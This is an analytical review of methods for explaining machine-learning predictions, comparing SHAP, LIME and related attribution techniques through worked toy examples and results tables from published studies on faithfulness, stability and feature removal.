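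Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, object to using gradients as the ground truth because a feature can have a negative slope and still raise the output, as it does here. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, make a related criticism of the OpenXAI benchmark, which uses the weights of a logistic regression as the ground truth even though they are the same for every input. SmoothGrad came closer to these weights than LIME and SHAP did, which is unsurprising because the gradient of a logistic regression is always proportional to its weights.

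### Additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer use models of the form

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_{D_j}),$$

where each term $f_j$ can be any function of a small set of features $D_j$. The true contributions are the values of the terms. A term with several features has no direct counterpart in an explanation that gives one number per feature, so an algorithm called MatchEffects looks for sums that one can compare:

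1. Link each term of the model to every number in the explanation that concerns one of its features.
2. Put everything that is connected, directly or through other links, into one group.
3. In each group, compare the sum of the model's terms with the sum of the explainer's numbers.

For $x_1^2 + x_2x_3$, this means checking $x_1$ alone, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ together. The toy model $4x_1x_2$ has only one group, so the test cannot detect a wrong division of the attribution between its two features. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that large groups make a perfect score trivial, so they also report how much the matched sets of features overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The toy model scores 1/2, because each single feature is half of the pair in the model's term.

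The explainers' outputs also need converting before they can be compared with the true contributions. SHAP values are deviations from an average, so Carmichael and Scheirer add back the average of the true contributions. For LIME, they multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. The LIME conversion can give the wrong contribution even if the surrogate fits perfectly. For example, near $x = -3$, the best line for the squared term $x^2$ is $-6x - 9$. Multiplying the coefficient by the feature's value gives 18 instead of 9, because it leaves out the intercept of −9, which isn't assigned to any feature.

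SHAP should get a perfect score. Under the interventional value function, features outside a group have no effect on the group's terms. Local accuracy therefore holds within each group, meaning the SHAP values of its features add up to the group's true contribution minus its average. Any error must come from approximating the SHAP values.

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and three other explainers. SHAPR estimates observational SHAP values, partial dependence plots (PDP) give the average output for each value of a feature, and MAPLE fits a linear model to the training cases that a tree ensemble treats as similar to the explained one. The explained models were generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and neural networks with an additive structure. The table gives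 the average cosine distance from the truth, which is 0 for the same direction and 1 for unrelated directions.

| Data and model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, GAM | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston house prices, network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), GAM | 0.000 | – | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
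| Reoffending (COMPAS), network | 0.001 | – | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| Home-equity credit (FICO), GAM | 0.003 | – | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| Home-equity credit (FICO), network | 0.001 | – | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| Handwritten digits, network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

SHAP's near-zero errors are expected, given how the test works. SHAPR did worse, which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer, but it estimates observational values, which can credit features that the model ignores.

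They also generated 2,000 artificial models from random formulas. All five explainers got worse with more features, more interactions, and more features per interaction. LIME seemed to improve with more features only because it failed to explain many of the models and succeeded on the simpler ones. SHAP stayed closest to the truth. If the argument above is right, SHAP's error grew because Kernel SHAP's estimates drifted away from the exact SHAP values. This test cannot show that exact SHAP values mishandle interactions.

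### Linear models

Rahnama and colleagues tested even simpler models, training linear regressions on 20 datasets and logistic regressions and naive Bayes classifiers on another 20. For linear regression, they took a feature's true contribution to be its weight times its value, $w_jx_j$. Logistic regression has the same form on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. Naive Bayes also adds up one term per feature on that scale.

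One study compared LIME and Kernel SHAP with local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces one feature with values from other cases and averages the change in output. It scored each method by the rank correlation between its attributions and the true contributions.

| Model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
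| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP work acceptably for linear regression but that nobody should trust them for high-stakes classification. They suggest the methods may do worse on classification because they explain probabilities, which are not linear in the features. But according to the paper's description of the set-up, both methods explained log-odds. Logistic regression is linear on that scale, just as linear regression is, so the type of model cannot explain why SHAP's score fell from 0.92 to 0.21.

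The data are a more likely cause. Six of the 20 classification datasets have only numerical features, and on these the logistic regression scores average 0.84 for LIME and 0.68 for SHAP. On the 14 datasets with categorical features, such as marital status, both methods average 0.01.

Part of this gap comes from measuring the true contributions from zero. Rahnama and colleagues made each category a separate feature, set to 1 if it applies and 0 otherwise. A person who is not widowed has a 0 for "widowed", so the true contribution of that feature is 0 by definition. SHAP compares the person with the average case, so it assigns a contribution to not being widowed too. Numerical features do not cause this problem because Rahnama and colleagues shifted them to have a mean of zero, which makes the two definitions agree.

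The choice of zero looks odd in one of their own examples. They trained a logistic regression on logical AND, which is true only if both inputs are 1, and both features got a weight of 0.422. At (1,0), the contributions they treat as true are 0.422 and 0, even though AND is false there because the second input is 0. If each feature is 1 half the time, the SHAP values of the log-odds are 0.211 and −0.211.

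The definition probably doesn't explain the whole drop to 0.01. Splitting categories also creates many more features, which makes LIME and Kernel SHAP estimates noisier. The figures themselves may also be unreliable. When Rahnama and colleagues replaced rank correlation with cosine similarity, SHAP's average for linear regression was 0.075, which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical rankings.

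### Features that the model does not use for this input

In the toy model at (1,0), changing $x_1$ alone leaves the output at 0 because $x_2 = 0$. SHAP still gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0.5. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, consider this kind of result a basic flaw, arguing that an explanation should give no importance to a feature that neither affects the output nor depends statistically on one that does. Their criticism applies even if the features are independent and the SHAP values are exact.

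Their main example has six independent features, spread evenly between −1 and 1:

$$f = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0,\\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0.\end{cases}$$

Feature $x_6$ is a switch between formulas, and $x_5$ has no effect on the output. For an input with $x_1 = 0.2$, $x_2 = 0.4$, $x_3 = 0.8$, $x_4 = -0.4$ and $x_6 = -0.3$, the switch selects the first formula, so the output is 0.6.

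Now learn the features in random order. If $x_3$ comes before $x_6$, we don't yet know which formula applies. There is a 50% chance that it includes $x_3$, so learning $x_3 = 0.8$ raises the expected output by 0.4. If $x_3$ comes after $x_6$, it changes nothing. The SHAP value of $x_3$ is the average, 0.2. The same reasoning gives:

| Feature | Value | In the formula for this input? | SHAP value |
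|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.2 | yes | 0.15 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | yes | 0.30 |
| $x_3$ | 0.8 | no | 0.20 |
| $x_4$ | −0.4 | no | −0.10 |
| $x_5$ | any | no | 0 |
| $x_6$ | −0.3 | as the switch | 0.05 |

The attributions correctly add up to 0.6, but $x_3$ gets a larger attribution than $x_1$. In general, SHAP multiplies the values of the two active features by 3/4 and those of the two inactive features by 1/4.

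Amoukou and Brunel prove a general formula for models that divide the input space into boxes and use a different linear function in each. Neural networks with common activation functions are also piecewise linear, but their regions are usually not boxes, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Amoukou and Brunel also claim that the formula allows credit for globally irrelevant features, by which they mean features that play no part in defining the boxes. But a feature that the model uses nowhere, such as $x_5$, always gets exactly 0.

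For LIME they offer no theorem, only a plot in which a feature from the inactive formula gets non-zero coefficients. The effect can be calculated for the default settings, whose weights are so flat that samples with $x_6 \le 0$ carry only 51% of the total weight for this input. LIME's coefficients therefore reflect 51% of the effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are in the active formula, and 49% of the effects of $x_3$ and $x_4$, which are in the inactive one.

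### Explaining regions instead of single inputs

Amoukou and Brunel's alternative is R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates). It gives one explanation to a whole group of inputs that the model treats alike:

1. Train a model on all the features, and one more model for each feature with that feature left out.
2. For each case and each feature, record how much worse the prediction is without the feature.
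3. Cluster the cases by these lists of losses, rather than by their feature values.
4. Assign a new input to the cluster whose members are closest to it, and report the cluster's average loss for each feature.

In the example with the switch, leaving out $x_1$ adds a squared error of $x_1^2$ if $x_6 \le 0$ and nothing otherwise. The average losses for $x_1$ to $x_6$ are (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3) in the region where $x_6 \le 0$ and (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3) in the region where $x_6 > 0$. The clusters are easy to tell apart, and the inactive features get zero.

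Amoukou and Brunel also state a theorem that R-LOCO's attributions depend only on the active formula if each cluster lies within one region, but their proof covers only features that don't define the regions. The theorem fails for $x_6$, whose loss depends on what the other formula would have predicted.

They tested R-LOCO on this model and two more complicated ones. For each input with $k$ active features, they counted how many of these were among the $k$ features with the largest attributions, leaving out the switch. LOCO is the global version of R-LOCO and gives every input the same explanation.

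| Method | Linear terms | Non-linear terms | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| LOCO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

SHAP's score of 0.41 on the linear model does not fit the theory. With factors of 3/4 for active features and 1/4 for inactive ones, exact SHAP values should find about 80% of the active features. Amoukou and Brunel used an exact algorithm, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. Their text also gives a range of 30% to 66% for SHAP and LIME, but the highest figure in their table is 53%. The experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on SHAP's scores.

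The scoring also suits R-LOCO because it depends only on which features are active, and these are the same throughout a region. An input with $x_1 = 0$ gets the same 1/3 for $x_1$ as an input with $x_1 = 1$, although $x_1$ adds nothing to the output when $x_1 = 0$. R-LOCO's numbers also lack signs, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

Amoukou and Brunel set features to zero and measured the change in the model's error on two real datasets, one about diabetes and one about Californian house prices. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data and for the three most important features in the house price data, but another regional method did slightly better on the house price features after those three. This measure closely resembles R-LOCO's own definition of importance, which gives R-LOCO an advantage.

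### A share of the departure from the average

Defenders of SHAP can reply that 0.2 is the right value for a different quantity, $x_3$'s contribution to the prediction's departure from the average. Inputs with $x_3 = 0.8$ have an output that is 0.4 higher on average. For this input, the switch cancels that effect through an interaction of −0.4 between $x_3$ and $x_6$. SHAP splits the interaction equally between the two features, so $x_3$ gets 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

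If $x_3$ were given the whole interaction, its attribution would be 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, as Amoukou and Brunel want. *GRANITE* (2026), a paper on another regional framework, lists whether a feature's attribution includes interactions fully, partly or not at all as one of four choices that define an attribution method. Leaving out one feature at a time counts interactions fully, but the attributions then no longer sum to the difference between the prediction and the average. In the toy model at (1,1), leaving out either feature lowers the expected output by 2, for a total of 4, but the prediction is only 3 above the average.

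Requiring zero for every feature that makes no difference by itself can also leave a prediction unexplained. At (0,0), changing either feature alone leaves the toy model's output at 0, so both would get zero, and the attributions would not account for the output being below average. SHAP gives each feature −0.5.

I find the reply convincing for exact SHAP values.

It accounts for the credit they give to inactive features, and for the part of the disagreement in Rahnama and colleagues' tests that comes from measuring contributions relative to zero. It does not justify Kernel SHAP's errors on large models, where the estimates differ from the SHAP values themselves, or LIME's errors, since LIME is supposed to approximate the model near the input. The SHAP ranking would also mislead someone who wants to change this particular prediction, because it puts $x_3$ above $x_1$, although the output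 stays at 0.6 whatever the value of $x_3$.

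## Does passing a consistency test show that an explanation is faithful?

Most consistency tests cannot show this, because an explainer can pass them without using the model at all. Suppose an explainer gives every feature an attribution of 1, whatever the input and the model. Its results are the same on every run, for neighbouring inputs and for different models. It even satisfies monotonicity, because an attribution that never changes never falls. It does fail prediction consistency, but an explainer that just prints the prediction passes that. (The recombination test is different, because it compares a sum of contributions with the model's output.)

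Whether a faithful explanation can fail depends on the test:

| Test | Can a faithful explanation fail? |
|---|---|
| Identical results on repeated runs | No, because the model and the input are the same each time |
| Monotonicity | Only if the attributions measure something other than contributions, such as slopes |
| Stability | Yes, if the model behaves differently at the two inputs |
| Prediction consistency | Yes, if the explanation describes effects but not the output, like the gradient of a linear model |
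| Agreement across models | Yes, if the models compute different functions |

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, require a method to give similar explanations for similar cases (stability) and distinct explanations for distinct cases, which rules out the constant explainer. They cite an experiment on saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that matter to an image classifier. Most kinds of map looked very similar for trained networks and networks with random weights, so they can't have reflected much of what the trained networks had learned.

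Swapping the SHAP values of the toy model's two features leaves the distances between explanations unchanged, so an explainer that swaps them meets both requirements whenever the correct SHAP values do. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

Another consistency test is whether different methods agree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods was wrong, since they may measure different things. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness if the methods share a limitation. For example, several methods that fit linear functions could agree and all miss the same interaction.

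*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) makes a similar point about language models that explain their answers in words. Most tests of such explanations edit the model's input or its stated reasoning and check whether the answer and the explanation still fit together. Parcalabescu and Frank call this self-consistency and consider it necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and explanations by separate internal processes. For feature attributions, stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness.

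### When the model itself changes

In the toy model, changing $x_1$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 4 at (1,1) and has no effect at (1,0). An explanation that reports the same effect at both inputs must be wrong about at least one of them.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model may reach the same label for two similar texts in different ways. With only two labels, even completely random reasoning would give both texts the same label half the time. The paper uses this argument against a common way of discrediting attribution methods, in which researchers search for two texts that have similar meanings and the same predicted label but very different attributions, and conclude that the method is unreliable. In one such study, changing fewer than 10% of the words lowered the rank correlation of the attributions by over 20%.

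To test this without relying on an attribution method, they built a classifier in two parts. The first part selects about 20% of the words in a film review, and the second predicts the sentiment from those words alone. They then replaced words with near-synonyms, looking for versions of each review that kept the label but changed the selection. When they replaced 10% of the words, 31.8% of the reviews had a version whose selected words did not overlap with the original selection, even counting synonyms as the same word. When they replaced 20%, the figure was 50.5%.

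The experiment shows that the same label does not imply the same reasoning. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the search looked for the worst case and each word is either selected or left out. A tiny change in a word's score can remove it from the selection, whereas a classifier that reads every word might shift only slightly. The result also doesn't show that the attribution methods are reliable, since a method can be unreliable on a model whose reasoning also changes. Ju and colleagues suggest testing methods on models that resist such attacks and leaving out predictions with low confidence. Both steps make a change of reasoning less likely but cannot rule it out.

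The main argument for stability is that people cannot do much with explanations that change between similar cases. Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, give the example of telling one loan applicant to increase their salary and another with a very similar profile to decrease it. They also cite user studies in which stability mattered to people judging a model's capability or learning about a new field.

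This is a good reason to want stability, but it doesn't make a stable explanation true. If the model responds to salary in opposite directions for the two applicants, giving both the same advice misleads one of them. Giving neither applicant advice about salary may still be sensible, because a small change in their circumstances could reverse the advice.

### Kernel width in the toy model

With LIME, we can calculate how much agreement between inputs it costs to match the model better at the explained input. Let each changed feature multiply a sample's weight by $w$, so that a sample with both features changed has weight $w^2$. Equal weights correspond to $w = 1$, and a narrower kernel to a smaller $w$. The share of the total weight on samples that keep a given feature's value is

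$$p = \frac{1}{1+w}.$$

The slope for $x_1$ is the weighted mean output where $x_1 = 1$ minus the weighted mean output where $x_1 = 0$. The second mean is always 0. At (1,1), samples with $x_1 = 1$ have an output of 4 if they keep $x_2 = 1$ and 0 otherwise. Those that keep it carry a share $p$ of the weight of the samples with $x_1 = 1$, so the slope is $4p$. At (1,0), keeping $x_2$ means that $x_2 = 0$, so only a share $1-p$ has an output of 4, and the slope is $4(1-p)$.

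The surrogate for (1,1) is $-4p^2 + 4px_1 + 4px_2$. At (1,1), it predicts $8p - 4p^2$, which is $4(1-p)^2$ less than the model's output of 4. The surrogate for (1,0) predicts too high a value at (1,0), by the same amount.

| Weight factor $w$ | $p$ | Error at the explained input | Coefficient of $x_1$ at (1,1) | Coefficient of $x_1$ at (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
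| 0.72 (default width) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If $e$ is the error and $D$ is the difference between the two coefficients, then $D = 4 - 4\sqrt{e}$, so reducing the error makes the explanations of the two inputs differ more. As the error approaches zero, the coefficients approach 4 and 0, which are the effects of changing $x_1$ alone. With equal weights, the coefficients are equal because LIME averages these two effects.

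The conflict comes from the interaction. In an additive model, the coefficients would be the same at both inputs with any kernel.

Differences between repeated runs on the same input follow another pattern, which depends on the number of features. Narrowing the kernel from equal weights to $w = 1/4$ lowers the coefficient's standard deviation from about $2/\sqrt{n}$ to $1.5/\sqrt{n}$, because the surrogate fits better. With many features, narrowing the kernel raises the standard deviation, because few samples keep much weight. With 20 features and $w = 1/4$, LIME's default 5,000 samples are equivalent to only about 11 equally weighted ones, too few to determine 20 coefficients and an intercept.

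An excellent fit does not guarantee stable coefficients either. *φ-Table* (2025), a paper on linear summaries of whole models, proves this with $f = X_1 + X_2$, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. The summary fits perfectly with coefficients of 1 and 1. Raising the first feature's estimated covariance with the output by $\delta$ and lowering the second's by the same amount moves each coefficient by $\delta/(1-\rho)$, in opposite directions. With $\rho = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the coefficients become 2 and 0, which gives the second feature no credit but still explains 99.5% of the variance.

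### Kernel width in experiments

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, ran LIME with many kernel widths on a model with one feature. As the kernel widened, repeated runs agreed more, but the surrogate explained less of the variance in the model's outputs (a lower $R^2$). OptiLIME therefore searches for the widest kernel that still reaches a chosen $R^2$. The paper's stability index may exaggerate the gain in agreement, because it checks whether the coefficients from different runs are statistically equal, and coefficients with wide margins of error pass that check more easily.

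They also explained a model that predicts the risk of death from health survey data, aiming for an $R^2$ of 0.9. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. We would expect such a difference if the model's predicted risk rises faster at older ages.

Narrowing LIME's kernel improves fidelity only up to a point, after which the fit collapses to a constant. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest for classifying wines and got a coefficient of zero for every feature at a kernel width of 0.1. Visani and colleagues point out that LIME's ridge penalty makes this worse, because it dominates the fit when the weights are tiny. Repeated runs would all return the same zeros, so a test that compares them would not detect the problem.

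Gaudel and colleagues' alternative, s-LIME, draws its samples at the desired distance from the input and weights them equally. For tabular data, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the features. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's gradient, if the gradient exists. The table compares the two methods on the COMPAS reoffending data, each at its best width.

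| Model | $R^2$, LIME | $R^2$, s-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Neural network | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Decision tree | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |

LIME and s-LIME sample different neighbourhoods, so their $R^2$ values may not be directly comparable. The recall of important features is stronger evidence. For the logistic regression, where the important features can be read directly from the model, s-LIME found all of them and LIME found 52%. Tree-based models don't benefit from s-LIME because their output is flat between thresholds. The gradient there is zero, and s-LIME's coefficients are also zero when $\sigma$ is small enough.

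Gaudel and colleagues left the effect on stability for future work. If the toy model's formula accepts any numbers as inputs, s-LIME's coefficients are 4 and 4 at (1,1) and 0 and 4 at (1,0), whatever the value of $\sigma$. The surrogate has no error at the explained input, and the two explanations differ as much as the model's behaviour does.

There is still no accepted rule for choosing LIME's kernel width. *BayLIME* (2020) says the best strategy is to try different settings and see whether the explanations make sense, and *Green LIME* (2025) still describes the choice as debated. Similar trade-offs occur outside LIME. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026), compressing heat maps for image classifiers more strongly could raise their stability but lower their fidelity.

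### Can an explanation become more stable at no cost?

Dhurandhar and colleagues designed LINEX (Locally INvariant EXplanations) to be more stable than LIME without being less faithful. LINEX randomly draws two sets of samples, with replacement, from LIME's perturbed samples. Each set has its own vector of coefficients, and the explanation is the sum of the two vectors. LINEX alternates between the sets, adjusting each one's coefficients to reduce the error that remains on its samples, but no coefficient may exceed a limit $\gamma$ in size.

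Suppose a feature's coefficient would be 3 if fitted to the first set alone and −1 if fitted to the second alone. The first set's coefficient rises and the second's falls until they reach $\gamma$ and $-\gamma$, which sum to zero. If the separate coefficients are 3 and 1, the first set's coefficient stops at $\gamma$, the second's settles at $1-\gamma$, and the sum is 1. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that, for independent features and a loose enough cap on the total size of the coefficients, the sum is always zero if the separate coefficients have different signs and equals the smaller one if they have the same sign.

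The table compares LINEX with the method that uses the same kind of samples. Infidelity is the average error at the explained input, and inconsistency is the average difference between the coefficients of neighbouring cases. Lower is better for both. MeLIME and MAPLE are related to LIME but use more realistic samples.

| Data | Compared method | Infidelity: that method, LINEX | Inconsistency: that method, LINEX |
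|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | LIME | 0.015, 0.013 | 0.319, 0.044 |
| Medical expenditure | LIME | 0.158, 0.130 | 0.005, 0.003 |
| Medical expenditure | MAPLE | 0.063, 0.098 | 0.007, 0.007 |
| Fashion images | MeLIME | 0.001, 0.100 | 0.007, 0.002 |
| CIFAR10 images | MeLIME | 0.100, 0.090 | 0.014, 0.006 |
| Film reviews | MeLIME | 0.029, 0.053 | 0.000, 0.000 |

LINEX improved stability without reducing fidelity on the flowers, on the CIFAR10 images and in the comparison with LIME on medical expenditure. On the fashion images, its error was a hundred times larger than MeLIME's. Dhurandhar and colleagues reply that MeLIME may be overfitting, and that LINEX highlights features such as sleeves and collars. Sensible-looking features are weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because models often don't use the features that people would. Ju and colleagues found that a reading-comprehension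 model gave the same answer in 64% of cases after they deleted the question. Blanking out LINEX's top-ranked pixels changed the classifier's output more than blanking out MeLIME's, which is a better argument for LINEX.

The large gain on the flowers probably comes from removing sampling noise. The standard setting used only ten perturbed samples per explanation, for a model with four features. Averaging LIME's coefficients over the two sets lowered the inconsistency from 0.319 to 0.143 and left the infidelity at 0.015. LINEX's tendency toward smaller coefficients also improves its score, since an explanation with only zeros would have an inconsistency of 0.

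LINEX cannot remove disagreements that come from the model itself. Both sets come from the same perturbed samples, so with enough samples they give nearly the same coefficients, and LINEX returns roughly what LIME would. In the toy model, that is $4p$ at (1,1) and $4(1-p)$ at (1,0), as before.

### Which inconsistencies count as errors?

Two explanations can't both be right if they differ by more than the correct attributions could. If the correct attributions of a feature in two cases differ by at most $B$, but the explanations differ by $D > B$, then at least one explanation is wrong by at least $(D-B)/2$.

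For repeated runs on the same input and model, $B = 0$, so any difference between the runs is an error, though it may be too small to matter.

For neighbouring inputs, $B$ depends on the model. For interventional SHAP values, $B$ is $2L$ times the distance between the inputs, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the model's output changes. With $L = 1$ and inputs 0.1 apart, the correct values can differ by at most 0.2. If the reported values differ by 0.5, at least one of them is wrong by 0.15 or more. The same reasoning applies to two models if their outputs are close on every input that the value function uses.

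Without such a bound, as with tree ensembles, a difference between two explanations is not evidence of an error. Explanations that differ by less than $B$ can still be wrong. For example, with enough samples and equal weights, LIME gives $x_1$ a coefficient of 2 at (1,1) on every run, but its surrogate's output differs from the model's by 1.

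## What changes when the parts of the methods are exchanged?

At (1,1), LIME gives $x_1$ a coefficient of 2, SHAP gives it 1.5 and feature ablation gives it 4. To find out where such differences come from, one can take the methods apart and exchange one part at a time. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods in a way that makes this possible. All 26 take features away from a model and observe what happens, and each results from three choices:

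1. Removal: how the method obtains an output when some features are missing.
2. Behaviour: which quantity the method tracks as features disappear, such as the prediction or its error.
3. Summary: how the method turns the results for many sets of features into an explanation, such as one number per feature.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP as first defined | Average over cases that share the known values | Prediction | Shapley value |
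| Kernel SHAP | Average over all cases | Prediction | Shapley value |
| LIME for tables | New values from other bins | Prediction | Linear fit |
| LIME for images | Grey patches | Prediction | Linear fit |
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Effect of removing one feature |
| LOCO | Retraining without the feature | Error over the dataset | Effect of removing one feature |

Covert and colleagues call simple ablation "occlusion" and use "feature ablation" for LOCO.

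In the toy model, LIME for tables removes $x_2$ in an odd way, by switching it to its other value. If only $x_1 = 1$ is kept, the output is therefore 0 when explaining (1,1) and 4 when explaining (1,0). The result depends on the value that LIME was supposed to remove, so Covert and colleagues argue that this procedure does not fully remove the feature.

### Eight explanations of one prediction

The table pairs each of two removal rules with each of four summaries for the toy model at (1,1). Both features get the same number, so each cell shows it once. "Adding one feature" is the change in output when the feature is added to the empty set. "Mean when included" is the average output over all sets that contain the feature.

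| Removal | Removing one feature | Adding one feature | Shapley value | Mean when included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average over the data | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

Occlusion gives the 4 and SHAP gives the 1.5. Combining zeros with Shapley values gives 2, but the framework's grid of existing methods has no entry for that combination. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, a shorter version of the same work, that every empty position in the grid is a viable new method.

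This new combination helps to explain why LIME and SHAP differ. With equal weights, LIME's linear fit to the outputs 0, 0, 0 and 4 gives each feature 2. The Shapley values of these outputs are also 2, so exchanging the summary doesn't change the attributions. Exchanging the removal rule changes them from 2 to 1.5, which accounts for the whole difference in this example.

With more than two features, the summary matters as well. Covert and colleagues show that LIME's regression, without a penalty, can return several known quantities depending on the kernel:

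- If only the full set and the sets that lack one feature have weight, it returns the effect of removing each feature.
- If only the empty set and the single features have weight, it returns the effect of adding each feature.
- With the Shapley kernel, it returns Shapley values.
- With equal weights, it returns Banzhaf values, which come from the study of voting power. A feature's Banzhaf value is the plain average of its contributions to all sets of the other features.

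Suppose the output is 1 if three features are all on and 0 otherwise, and removing a feature switches it off. Removing any one feature from the full set lowers the output by 1, and adding any one to the empty set leaves the output at 0. The Shapley value of each feature is 1/3 and the Banzhaf value is 1/4, so only the Shapley values add up to the output. Banzhaf values have the advantage that when two features are merged into one, the merged feature's value is the sum of the two it replaces, which is 1/2 here. The merged feature's Shapley value is also 1/2, but the Shapley values of the two original features add up to 2/3. Covert and colleagues prefer Shapley values overall but accept that the better property may depend on the use.

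Explaining a different behaviour of the model can change the sign of a feature's attribution. Suppose we explain the toy model's negative squared error at (1,1), so that higher is better, and remove features by averaging over the data. If the true value is 4, each feature has a Shapley value of 4.5, because it brought the prediction closer to the truth. If the true value is 0, each has −7.5. The prediction is 4 in both cases, and explaining it instead gives each feature a SHAP value of 1.5.

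### Experiments with 80 combinations

Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new, on three datasets. For a tree ensemble that predicts income from 12 census features, they combined six removal rules with five summaries and explained 256 predictions with each of the 30 resulting methods. One removal rule required training a separate model for every subset of the features.

The "mean when included" summary gave very different explanations from all the others, while Shapley and Banzhaf values were relatively close. Among the removal rules, default values (the mean or the most common value) and random values spread evenly over each feature's range differed most from the others. The remaining rules gave fairly similar explanations, although some approximate the interventional value function and some the observational one. Drawing each missing feature separately or taking all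 of them from the same case made almost no difference, so either the features were only weakly related or the model did not use their relationships. The dispute over the two value functions may therefore matter little on some datasets.

It mattered much more for a network that recognises handwritten digits, where neighbouring pixels are strongly related. Covert and colleagues explained the network's loss, a measure of its error. To score an explanation, they removed pixels from the most to the least important and averaged the loss across the removals. A high score means the pixels ranked as most important were ones the network needed. They also varied how the test itself removed pixels. The table shows the scores for explanations that use Shapley values.

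| Removal in the explanation | Test uses zeros | Test uses a surrogate | Test uses a model trained with missing pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Evenly spread random values | 5.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Each pixel drawn separately from the data | 5.61 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| All missing pixels from one image | 6.80 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Surrogate | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

The surrogate in this table is a second network trained to imitate the original when pixels are missing, unlike LIME's surrogate, which is a linear model. It approximates the observational value function. When the test replaces missing pixels with zeros, the explanation that also uses zeros ranks first and the surrogate explanation ranks last. When the test uses the surrogate, this order is reversed. The third test does not handle missing pixels in the same way as any of the explanations, but it uses a model trained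 with missing pixels, which also learns to infer them from the visible ones. Covert and colleagues therefore expect this test to favour observational explanations, and they note that it measures the information in the pixels rather than faithfulness to the original network.

One can combine any removal rule with any summary, but some combinations work badly. In the surrogate test, surrogate removal scored 3.15 when summarised by Shapley values but only 0.43 when summarised by the effect of removing one pixel at a time. Removing a single pixel has little effect if its value can be inferred from its neighbours. Covert and colleagues point out that removing one feature at a time, though common, can be incompatible with a close approximation of the observational value function.

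### What should replace a missing feature?

In Janzing and colleagues' example, the model returns $x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. At (1,1), the two value functions differ on only one set, the one containing just $x_2$. The interventional function averages over $x_1$ and gives 0.5, while the observational function conditions on $x_2 = 1$, which implies $x_1 = 1$, and gives 1. This difference changes the SHAP values from (0.5, 0) with the interventional function to (0.25, 0.25) with the observational one. If we kept the observational function but scored each feature by the effect of removing it alone, both would get 0, because each feature's value can be inferred from the other's.

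People who want attributions to be true to the model favour (0.5, 0), because the model does not use $x_2$ and changing $x_2$ alone would not change the output. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, criticise the observational function for giving credit to features that the model does not use.

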